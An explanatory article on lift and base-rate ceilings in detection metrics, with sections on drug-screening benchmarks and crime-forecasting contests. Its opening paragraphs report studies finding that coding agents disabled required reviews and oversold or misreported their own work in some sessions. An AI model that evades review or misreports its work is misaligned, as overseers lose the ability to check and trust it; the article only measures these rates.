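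In August 2026, researchers had a language model judge 8,600 coding-agent sessions from public logs and their own traffic. They found severe monitor evasion, such as disabling a required review, in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling of the agent's work in 1.8%. A second model challenged each severe verdict, which removes false positives but cannot recover cases the first model missed. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. If that user contributed only a small part of the sessions, the evasion rate among everyone else was about 1%. Many sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

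A broader definition gives a much higher rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. In 20,574 sessions, they found about 3,600 episodes in which the agent misreported its own work, or about 18 per 100 sessions. The base rate would be at most about 18%, if every episode fell in a different session. At that rate, ten times the rate of severe overselling, the maximum lift with a small flag budget would be about 5.7 instead of 55.

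The estimated base rate also depends on how strict the labelling is. A language model first extracted 29,896 episodes of all kinds, and a second pass kept only 53.9% of them. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. Tang and colleagues did not count cases where a developer silently fixed the agent's work. Some of their logs came from developers who had chosen to publish them.

Some studies reduce labeling by screening a random sample first, so the base rate estimate also depends on the screen's recall. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use might disempower people, a small model discarded irrelevant Claude conversations before a closer analysis. It kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment or a factor that amplifies it. A base rate that counts only what passes such a screen is about 10% too low, and a detector's recall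 calculated from it is about 11% too high.

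## Virtual drug screening: a benchmark that limits the lift it can show

The builders of a drug-screening benchmark choose its base rate rather than estimating it as Pinterest does, and that choice caps the lift any method can show. In one widely used benchmark the cap averages about 62, but a method would need a lift of around 1,000 to replace laboratory screening.

### Enrichment is lift

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein, called the target. Laboratories look for compounds that bind to it, called actives, by testing hundreds of thousands of candidates. In virtual screening, a program first predicts how well each compound in a library will bind, and chemists then test only the top-ranked ones.

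The usual measure of success is the enrichment factor. Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues (2017), in *The power metric*, define it as the fraction of actives among the selected compounds divided by the fraction in the whole library. That is precision divided by base rate, or lift. The field's other terms also have counterparts:

| Virtual screening | Detection |
|---|---|
| N compounds, n of them active | N items, H of them positive |
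| N_s compounds selected, n_s of them active | K items flagged, h of them positive |
| Selection fraction, χ | Flag budget, b |
| Fraction of actives, R_a | Base rate, π |
| Enrichment factor, EF | Lift, L |
| Relative enrichment factor | Share of ceiling, S |
| ROC enrichment | Likelihood ratio, Λ |

### The limit set by the decoys

To test a screening program, researchers mix known actives with decoys, compounds they presume to be inactive. In *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024) report that DUD-E, a benchmark with 102 targets, has an average of 61 decoys per active, and they give this ratio as the highest possible enrichment factor. The exact limit is the total number of compounds divided by the number of actives, which is 62, and it applies only if the selected fraction is no larger than the base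 rate.

In general, the limit is the maximum lift from the first section. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (Nicholls, 2014) gives it as min(1/χ, 1 + inactives per active). The table applies this formula to several test sets. *TopU-LBVS* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratios of inactives to actives for three of them, and *BindCLIP* (2026) describes the set with 676 actives and 96,278 inactives.

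| Test set | Inactives per active | Maximum at 5% | Maximum at 1% | Maximum at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEKOIS 2.0 | 30 | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| TopU-LBVS | 40 | 20 | 41 | 41 |
| DUD-E (average) | 61 | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| BindCLIP's additional set | 142 | 20 | 100 | 143 |
| MUV | 500 | 20 | 100 | 501 |

Brocidiacono and colleagues' target lift of 1,000 comes from a comparison with laboratory screening. Suppose a laboratory tests 500,000 random compounds and finds 100 actives, a base rate of 0.02%. To match this, a virtual screen that sends only 500 compounds to the laboratory must also find 100 actives, which would give it a precision of 20% and a lift of 1,000.

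To show a lift of 1,000, a benchmark would need 999 decoys per active, or about 200,000 decoys for 200 actives. The scoring method in *Look mom, no experimental data!* (Brocidiacono, Wellnitz and colleagues, 2025) takes 2.5 seconds per compound on one graphics processor, so scoring that many would take almost six days per target. Some decoys would also bind. If one in 1,000 did, the set would contain about 200 unrecognised actives. A perfect method would rank both groups of actives equally highly, so about half of its top 200 compounds would count as errors and its measured lift would be about 500.

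*DOCKSTRING* (2021) has a maximum enrichment of 1,000 in its screening task, but it labels compounds as active using computed docking scores rather than measured binding, to avoid the cost of experiments.

### Two good methods near the limit

Suppose a test set has 100 actives and 6,100 decoys, and two methods each select the top 1%, or 62 compounds. Method A selects 55 actives and 7 decoys, for a lift of 55. Method B selects 61 actives and 1 decoy, for a lift of 61, which looks about 11% better.

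If the same two score cutoffs were applied to a library of a million compounds, of which 100 are active, method A would select about 1,200 compounds to find 55 actives, and method B about 225 to find 61. Their lifts would be about 460 and 2,700. The difference between selecting 7 decoys and 1, which hardly affects lift in the benchmark, has a large effect when inactive compounds outnumber actives by 10,000 to one.

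The benchmark also has too few decoys to measure B's error rate well. Allowing for sampling error in that single decoy, B's precision in the large library could be anywhere from about 6% to 94%. A better formula can remove the ceiling, but it would not narrow this range.

### The Bayes enrichment factor

Lift equals both P/π and R/b. The usual enrichment factor estimates P/π from a mixture of actives and decoys. Brocidiacono and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to switch to R/b and estimate it from two groups that they score separately. The result is the Bayes enrichment factor:

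EFᴮ = fraction of actives above the cutoff / fraction of random compounds above the cutoff.

When the selection fraction χ is 1%, the cutoff is the score that 1% of the random compounds exceed. Known actives don't count toward that 1%, so adding more of them to the benchmark does not lower the maximum lift, which is always 1/χ.

The random compounds can include actives. If they are a fair sample of the library, they include actives at the library's rate, and EFᴮ estimates the lift there. If they are all inactive, EFᴮ is the likelihood ratio, the limit that lift approaches as positives become rare. For method B, the lift is about 2,700 and the likelihood ratio is about 3,700.

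Nicholls had already recommended a similar calculation, ROC enrichment, which divides the fraction of actives found by the fraction of inactives found. When researchers apply EFᴮ to DUD-E and use its decoys as the random compounds, the two measures are the same. The advantage of EFᴮ is that researchers don't have to establish that the comparison compounds don't bind.

EFᴮ assumes that the known actives score like the undiscovered ones in the library, and that the random compounds come from the same range of chemistry as the actives. DUD-E violates the second assumption because its actives come from ChEMBL, a database of measured activity, and its decoys come from ZINC, a catalogue of compounds. A machine learning model can exploit small differences between these sources without learning anything about binding.

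A ceiling also remains, but it now depends on the number of random compounds. With 1,000 of them, the smallest measurable fraction is 0.1%, so the highest possible EFᴮ is 1,000. The cutoff is then the score of a single random compound, and by chance the fraction of the whole library above it could be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.37%.

### Results for existing models

Brocidiacono and colleagues recalculated published DUD-E results with both formulas. Vina and Vinardo are conventional scoring functions, and the other rows show neural networks that predict either binding strength (affinity) or whether the compound is in the right position (pose). The figures are medians across targets.

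| Model | EF at 1% | EFᴮ at 1% | EF at 0.1% | EFᴮ at 0.1% | Highest EFᴮ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vina | 7.0 | 7.7 | 11 | 12 | 32 |
| Vinardo | 11 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| Default (affinity) | 15 | 18 | 32 | 50 | 130 |
| Dense (affinity) | 18 | 21 | 32 | 55 | 100 |
| Dense (pose) | 21 | 23 | 42 | 77 | 160 |

The formulas nearly agree at 1%. At 0.1% they still agree for the weaker models, but the best network's lead over Vina is 3.8-fold by the old formula and 6.4-fold by the new one. The old formula shrinks the differences between methods well before a method reaches the limit. For example, a likelihood ratio of 77 corresponds to a lift of only about 35 at DUD-E's base rate.

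The last column gives the highest EFᴮ at any measurable cutoff. Brocidiacono and colleagues propose it as the best guess at performance in a real screen, assuming that enrichment keeps rising as the selection gets smaller. They recommend looking at the lower end of its confidence interval.

They also built a new benchmark, BayesBind, with 25 targets, each with 1,000 random compounds and an average of 187 actives. The random compounds come from the same source as the actives. Performance is far worse than on DUD-E, where Vina's median highest EFᴮ is 32. On BayesBind, Vina's median is 3.0 on the validation targets and 2.7 on the test targets, and the commercial program Glide reaches 5.7 and 5.5. The best result for a single target is 50, by Vina, with an interval from 3.5 to 100.

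Even these low figures overstate the programs' performance, because choosing the best cutoff after the fact lets luck raise the score. EFᴮ is always 1 when every compound is selected, so its maximum cannot be lower than 1. If 187 actives and 1,000 random compounds were ranked at random, the maximum would have a median of around 2 and would be at least 5.3 about 19% of the time. Vina's medians are therefore not far above what a random ranking would give.

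Brocidiacono and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the benchmarks. DUD-E's actives tend to bind more tightly, which may make them easier to recognise, and its decoys come from a different source. All of BayesBind's random compounds bind to at least one protein, so a program may also have to tell selective binders from compounds that bind to many proteins.

One simple method, which scores a compound by its similarity to known protein–compound pairs in the training data, reached medians of 34 and 11 on BayesBind. Brocidiacono and colleagues attribute this to training pairs that were too similar to the test pairs, and they removed the targets where the method did best. Changing the formula does not correct for such leakage. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports leakage in another standard benchmark for enrichment at 1%.

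### Dividing by the maximum

An older remedy is the relative enrichment factor, which is the same measure as the share of ceiling. Lopes and colleagues compared it with other measures in simulations where actives follow an exponential distribution down the ranking. The table shows their results for a good model that selects 1% of 5,000 compounds. The row of maximums is calculated from the formula above.

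| Measure | 1% active | 5% active | 20% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment factor | 17.2 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| Maximum enrichment factor | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Relative enrichment factor | 17% | 70% | 100% |
| ROC enrichment | 21 | 47 | undefined |
| Power metric | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

As actives become more common, the enrichment factor falls to its limit and the relative version, which divides it by its maximum, rises to 100%. The relative version shows that the benchmark is saturated, but it cannot recover the differences between methods that saturation has hidden. Methods A and B would also both score 100% if they had selected no decoys.

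ROC enrichment changes too, although Nicholls recommends it because it does not depend on the ratio of inactives to actives. Nicholls fixes the fraction of inactives selected, whereas the simulation selects a fixed 1% of all compounds, so selecting more actives leaves room for fewer inactives. The simulation also fixes where actives fall in the whole list, so how well the ranking separates actives from inactives changes with the base rate.

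Mahood, Komorníková and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks and Models for Enzyme Specificity Prediction*, use the relative version to test whether models can rank the substances an enzyme acts on. They note that the division can hide how well a random ranking would do, so they subtract the random ranking's score, which is 1 divided by the maximum enrichment. A random ranking then scores 0, but a perfect one scores less than 1, by an amount that depends on the enzyme. Dividing the result by the difference between the perfect and random rankings' scores, as in the first section, would make a perfect ranking score 1 for every enzyme.

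In one test by Mahood and colleagues, the model beat the random baseline for only 10% of 77 enzymes when judged on its top 10% of substances, which was one substance out of ten. They had excluded enzymes with no positive substances, so a random pick would have succeeded for at least 10% of the enzymes on average. The model therefore did no better than chance at this cutoff.

### The power metric

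Lopes and colleagues propose the power metric, R/(R + F), where R is recall and F is the false positive rate. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals Λ/(Λ + 1), where Λ is the likelihood ratio.

They prefer the power metric to informedness, R − F, because informedness can give the same score to very different selections. Suppose 1% of 10,000 compounds are active. One method selects 4,050 compounds and finds 90 actives, while another selects 150 and finds 51. Informedness is 0.5 for both, but the power metric is 0.69 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Their lifts are 2.2 and 34, respectively.

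However, the power metric barely separates good methods. Methods A and B score 0.998 and 0.9997, although B would need less than a fifth as many laboratory tests in the large library. Šícho, Voršilák and Svozil (2018), in *Comment on "The power metric"*, object that the metric hides the effect of false positives for good models. They also show that it ranks methods tested on the same data in the same order as precision, and equals precision when half of the compounds are active.

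De Winter and Lopes (2018), in *Reply to the comment made by Šicho, Vorśilák and Svozil*, answer that enrichment measures can be converted into one another, so the choice depends on the user's aims. They also interpret the power metric as the share of attainable recall a method achieves. This interpretation holds only if the cutoff is defined as R + F instead of the usual fraction of compounds selected. Under the usual definition, method A reaches 89% of the attainable recall, not 99.8%.

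The power metric can also mislead when a selection contains few actives. In the simulations, a weak but better-than-random model scored an average of 0.39 when it selected 50 compounds from a set of 5,000 that contained 50 actives. Random selection has R = F, so it should score 0.5. The model's average fell below that because many runs selected no actives and scored 0.

### Rewarding actives near the top

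An enrichment factor ignores the order of compounds within the selection. Method A's lift is 55 whether its seven decoys are in the first seven places or the last seven, but a chemist who can test only ten compounds would find more actives if the decoys came last. *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (Truchon and Bayly, 2007) raises this objection and proposes BEDROC, a score that gives more weight to actives near the top.

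An active at rank r among N compounds gets a weight of e^(−αr/N). Robust initial enhancement, a weighted form of lift, is the sum of these weights divided by the sum expected from a random order. BEDROC rescales it so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. A larger α puts more of the weight near the top of the ranking. At α = 20, about 80% of the maximum score comes from the first 8% of the ranking. At α = 80.5, a common setting, that share comes from the first 2%, as *An accurate nucleic acid-small molecule docking framework via geometric deep learning* (2026) explains.

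BEDROC therefore needs no hard cutoff, but it still depends on the fraction of actives, which appears in the formula in *AANet* (2025). At α = 80.5, the highest possible weighted lift is about 45 with DUD-E's 61 decoys per active and about 77 if one compound in 1,000 is active. BEDROC divides by roughly this maximum, so it has the same weakness as the relative enrichment factor.

Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009), in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening*, warn against comparing BEDROC scores across different sets of compounds or values of α. With 1,000 compounds and α = 20, 5% of random orderings score above 0.20 if five compounds are active, and above 0.14 if twenty are. They also found that weighting the top of the ranking too heavily makes real early enrichment harder to detect, because the score then depends on only a few compounds.

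Nicholls goes further and defends AUROC, which uses every compound, arguing that it predicts early enrichment better than measures designed for that purpose when averaged over many targets. BayesBind reports an exception in which a neural network called BANANA had the highest median AUROC on seven validation targets (0.72) but an EFᴮ at 1% of only 0.20, meaning it found fewer actives in the top 1% than random selection would.

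### What newer benchmarks use

The older measures remain common. *BindCLIP* reports AUROC, BEDROC and enrichment factors on DUD-E and LIT-PCBA. *Curvature-Guided Geometric Representation for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction* (2026) reports enrichment at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5% on part of DUD-E. At DUD-E's average ratio, the first three cutoffs have the same limit of 62.

The term "enrichment factor" can also refer to different calculations. *ANTIOCH-VS* (2026) sets the cutoff at the top 1% of decoys instead of the top 1% of all compounds, so its enrichment factor is ROC enrichment. For the protein JAK2, with 107 actives and 6,500 decoys, a perfect method would score 100 by this definition and about 62 by the usual one.

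Brocidiacono and colleagues (2025) used EFᴮ as their main measure for six proteins, but with decoys matched to the actives instead of random compounds. When the programs used the same docking software to position the compounds, Vina had the highest median for the maximum EFᴮ (16), the new method had the highest EFᴮ at 1% (6.2), and the neural network GNINA had the highest AUROC (0.68). The intervals for the maximum EFᴮ, 4.7 to 25 for Vina and 7.8 to 33 for the new method, were too wide to show which was better.

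They also used an earlier version of their method to screen 170,000 compounds for binding to BRD4, a cancer target. Two of the top ten were already known to bind. Three others did not bind when tested, and the laboratory could not obtain the remaining five. Precision was therefore at least 20%, but the lift is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 170,000 bind. If one in 1,000 does, the lift was at least 200, more than three times the highest average lift possible on DUD-E.

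Zhou and colleagues keep the ordinary enrichment factor and a low ratio of 40 decoys per active. Their decoys closely resemble the actives, and they argue that a much higher ratio would often require easier decoys, which would change what the benchmark tests. When they replaced random decoys with these harder ones for seven targets, average enrichment at 1% fell from 21.2 to 5.5, a factor of 3.9. This understates the drop, because enrichment cannot exceed 41 when there are 40 decoys per active. If the averages came from a single set of compounds, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from about 43 to 6, a factor of 7.

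## Crime forecasting: what happens when lift or share of ceiling is the score to win

Crime forecasters can influence their own lift by choosing how much of a city to flag, whereas in drug screening the builders of a benchmark limit the lift that a method can show. In 2017, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, ran a forecasting contest with up to $1.2 million in prizes. Half of the prizes were for the highest lift and half for the highest share of ceiling. In the division for large businesses, the same team won both prizes in only three of 20 categories, according to the institute's list of winners.

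### Recall and lift on a map

A forecaster divides a city into cells and marks a few of them as hotspots, where crime should be most common in the coming weeks. The positives are crimes, but the flags are cells. The flag budget is therefore the hotspots' share of the city's area, and recall is the share of crimes that happen inside them. Criminologists call this recall the hit rate. If n of the city's N crimes fall in hotspots with area a, and the whole city has area A, the contest's two scores are

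prediction accuracy index (PAI) = (n/N)/(a/A)

prediction efficiency index (PEI) = n/n*,

where n* is the largest number of crimes that hotspots with the same total area could have contained.

The accuracy index is lift, and the efficiency index is the share of ceiling.

A cell can hold many crimes, so this ceiling depends on how unevenly crimes are spread across cells. The formula b/π does not apply because it assumes that each flag catches at most one positive. In *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is*, White and Hunt (2022) explain that an analyst can find the ceiling by sorting the cells by actual crimes per unit of area, then adding up the crimes in the densest cells until the permitted area runs out. If the last cell does not fit, the analyst counts a fraction of it. The ceiling can be calculated only after the forecast period, because it requires the actual crime counts.

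Conduent Public Safety Solutions' *Real Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* (2017), a contestant's account of its own entry, gives the counts for street crimes in Portland, Oregon, in March 2017. The company marked 20 square cells, each 600 feet wide. Mohler and Porter, in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, put the city's total for the month at 2,680 street crimes. The 20 fullest cells held 300 of them, so the recall ceiling was 11.2%. If each cell could hold only one crime, the ceiling would have been 0.7%. Conduent's cells held 282 crimes, a recall of 10.5% and 94% of the ceiling. They covered about 0.17% of the city, so the lift was about 60 and the maximum lift about 64.

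### One ranking, two best budgets

In a hypothetical city with 100 equal-sized cells and 100 crimes, the four cells with the most crimes hold 25, 20, 6 and 5. A forecaster ranks the cell with 20 crimes first, followed by the cells with 5, 25 and 6. The table shows the scores for different numbers of hotspots.

| Cells forecast | Crimes caught | Most that could be caught | Lift | Share of ceiling |
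|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 12.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 50 | 51 | 16.7 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 56 | 56 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 |

The forecaster should submit one cell to win on lift, and at least three to do well on share of ceiling. Extra cells raise lift only if their marginal lift, the measure used for payment fraud, is higher than the lift so far. The second and third cells average 15 crimes each, fewer than the 20 in the first, so adding them lowers lift. It raises the share of ceiling because the forecast gains 30 crimes while the ceiling gains only 26.

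Forecasters who know which score counts before they choose the budget can therefore raise that score without improving the forecast. Conduent's cell with the most street crimes had 28, so an entry flagging only that cell would have had a lift of about 120, twice that of the full entry.

The contest's rules limited this freedom but did not remove it. Hotspots had to cover 0.25 to 0.75 of Portland's 147.71 square miles, or 0.17% to 0.51% of the city. Contestants designed their own grids, with cells of 62,500 to 360,000 square feet (250 to 600 feet on a side, if square). They could forecast four categories of calls to the police (burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls) over five periods, from one week to three months. All forecasts were due before the first period began, so nobody could fit a forecast to the results.

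### How contestants chose their areas

Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods*, describe an entry designed for a high share of ceiling. They point out that the cells that maximise this score often do not maximise lift.

Flaxman and colleagues' model predicts the number of crimes in each cell from smoothed maps of crimes in several earlier periods. It adds a flexible surface that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby places and times tend to have similar crime rates. For each of the 20 forecasts, they tried many combinations of settings, including the size, shape and rotation of the cells and the total area of the hotspots. They selected the one with the highest average share of ceiling in tests on five earlier years.

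The entry won nine prizes, seven for share of ceiling and two for lift. Both lift prizes were for burglary forecasts that also won on share, so the two scores do not always conflict. Flaxman and colleagues later compared their model with a single smoothed map that used standard settings. Their model did better in 18 of the 20 forecasts, and its share of ceiling averaged 0.16 higher. Removing the flexible surface lowered the share by only 0.05 on average, so much of the gain came from tuning the smoothed maps.

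The areas they submitted ranged from the smallest allowed to the largest. The five forecasts that used the smallest cells all covered at least 0.72 square miles and were for burglary or car theft over a month or less. The ceiling probably explains these large areas. Even the minimum area contains 112 of the smallest cells, and Portland had only 20 burglaries in the first week of March and 41 in the first two weeks, so perfect hotspots could have caught all of them at any permitted area. The share of ceiling was therefore equal to recall, which favours a larger area.

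Lift instead rewards forecasting a small area. Catching one of the 20 burglaries gives a lift of 29.5 at the minimum area but only about 10 at 0.72 square miles. Mohler and Porter set out to maximise lift and used the smallest permitted cells. Their published scores imply that all 20 of their forecasts covered the minimum area. They also adjusted the shape, position and rotation of the grid to raise lift further, and won nine of the 20 lift prizes in the same division.

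Bogucki, Milczek and Miziuła, in *A simple crime hotspot forecasting algorithm*, found in early tests that many small hotspots gave the highest lift, while a few large ones gave the highest share of ceiling. Since each score had its own prize, they tossed a coin for each of the 20 forecasts to decide which score to pursue. They won eight prizes with a method that mainly counted past crimes in each cell, giving more weight to recent ones. Their forecast of all calls over two months reached 98.9% of its ceiling.

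### Why a fixed area is not enough

Mohler and Porter argue that the conflict between the scores rarely matters in practice. A police department with fixed resources can patrol a fixed number of hotspots, and lift and share of ceiling then rank forecasts in the same order. This is true if the forecasts use the same grid, but the two scores can rank them differently if they do not, as the March street crimes show.

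| | Conduent | Mohler and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Area of hotspots, square miles | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Cells marked | 20 | 112 |
| Street crimes caught | 282 | about 400 |
| Most that the grid allowed | 300 | at least 420 |
| Lift | 60 | 88 |
| Share of ceiling | 94% | at most 94% |
| Prize won | share of ceiling | lift |

Conduent won the prize for efficiency, although Mohler and Porter's entry caught about 40% more crimes in a slightly smaller area. Conduent caught 282 crimes, or 94% of the 300 that a perfect forecast on its grid would have caught. That ceiling was low because Conduent chose large cells, and Mohler and Porter actually caught about 100 more crimes than it allowed. Their entry did not win on share of ceiling, so its share was at most 94%, and its ceiling was therefore at least 420 crimes, the lower bound in the table. Conduent's 282 crimes would be at most about two thirds of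 that ceiling.

Small cells can fit more tightly around places with many crimes. Bogucki and colleagues noticed that the records often assign all the crimes at a store or shelter to a single point near its entrance. A large cell around such a point uses up area on quieter streets. But 112 scattered small cells may be harder to patrol than 20 larger ones. White and Hunt note that police departments may prefer hotspots that are close together, which neither score rewards.

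Hunt (2018), in *NIJ’s Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, compared the 62 algorithms entered in the contest. Forecasts with smaller cells or a smaller total area tended to have higher lift, but not a higher share of ceiling. Hunt warns that switching to smaller cells could raise a police department's lift without making its strategy more effective, and advises keeping the cell size constant. Hunt also suggests that lift may need a penalty for small cells. But if the cost of patrols depends on area, such a penalty would hide a real improvement when a forecast catches more crimes in the same area.

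### Prizes decided by one or two burglaries

For rare crimes, luck may have mattered more than the area or the grid. A randomly chosen 0.17% of Portland would have a 3.3% chance of containing at least one of the week's 20 burglaries, if they occurred independently. If 60 contestants had each picked the minimum area at random, we would expect about two to catch a burglary and report a lift of almost 30. Eight small teams tied for the highest share of ceiling in this category. Ties were likely because every entry could flag at least 20 cells, so the ceiling was all 20 burglaries and the share could only be a multiple of 5%.

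Bogucki and colleagues attribute their own burglary prize to luck, although that forecast covered three months and 268 burglaries. They also attribute to luck the prizes for shorter burglary forecasts and for car theft forecasts of a month or less. Flaxman and colleagues won five of their nine prizes in those categories, but they also made 13 successive one-week forecasts with the same settings and found little sign that their model had done well only in the first week.

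### Penalties and curves

Another criticism of the accuracy index is that it can favour a forecast that finds less crime. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, imagine three hotspots that each cover 1% of a city and contain 10%, 9% and 8% of its crimes. A model that finds only the first has a lift of 10, while one that finds all three catches 27% of crimes but has a lift of 9.

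Joshi and colleagues propose a penalised index,

(n/N)/(a/A)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives lift, and setting it to 0 gives recall. A department that can patrol 2% of the city would choose α so that the score of the best possible hotspots peaks at 2%. In the example, α is 0.9, and the model with three hotspots wins narrowly, by 6.34 to 6.31.

The penalty removes lift's fixed reference point. A random forecast has an expected lift of 1 at any budget, but its expected penalised score is (a/A)^(1 − α). With α at 0.9, that is 0.63 for 1% of the city and 1 for the whole city. Joshi and colleagues also suggest setting α equal to each forecast's hit rate, which creates a larger problem because the score can then favour marking far more of the city. The three hotspots then score 0.70, but marking all 15 hotspots in their example, which cover 42% of the city, would score 1.71.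 A department that knows it can patrol 2% of the city could instead require every forecast to cover exactly 2% on the same grid, and compare how many crimes fall inside each forecast's area.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping*, object that a single lift depends on an arbitrary choice of how much area to flag. They propose plotting lift for every size of flagged area, which means dividing each recall on the cumulative gains curve by its budget. They tested three methods by forecasting residential burglaries in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for eight weeks and averaging the lift over flagged areas from 0% to 25% of the city.

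All three curves peaked at around 2% of the city. With a perfect ranking, lift never rises as the area grows, so the rise before the peak means that the methods did not rank the cells with the most burglaries highest. Hu and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to recent crimes, clearly beat the other two up to about 5% of the city, but its advantage was less evident beyond that. A department that can patrol 10% of the city would therefore have less reason to choose it than one that can patrol 2%.

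Hu and colleagues mapped hotspots covering 2% of the city, and they say they chose this percentage because their method was most accurate at it. In the first week, their method's hotspots contained 14 of 84 burglaries, a lift of 8.3, while each of the other methods' hotspots contained 11, a lift of 6.5. The full curve shows that this comparison uses the most favourable percentage. A department can't choose a method from the curve alone, because the choice depends on how much of the city its officers can patrol.
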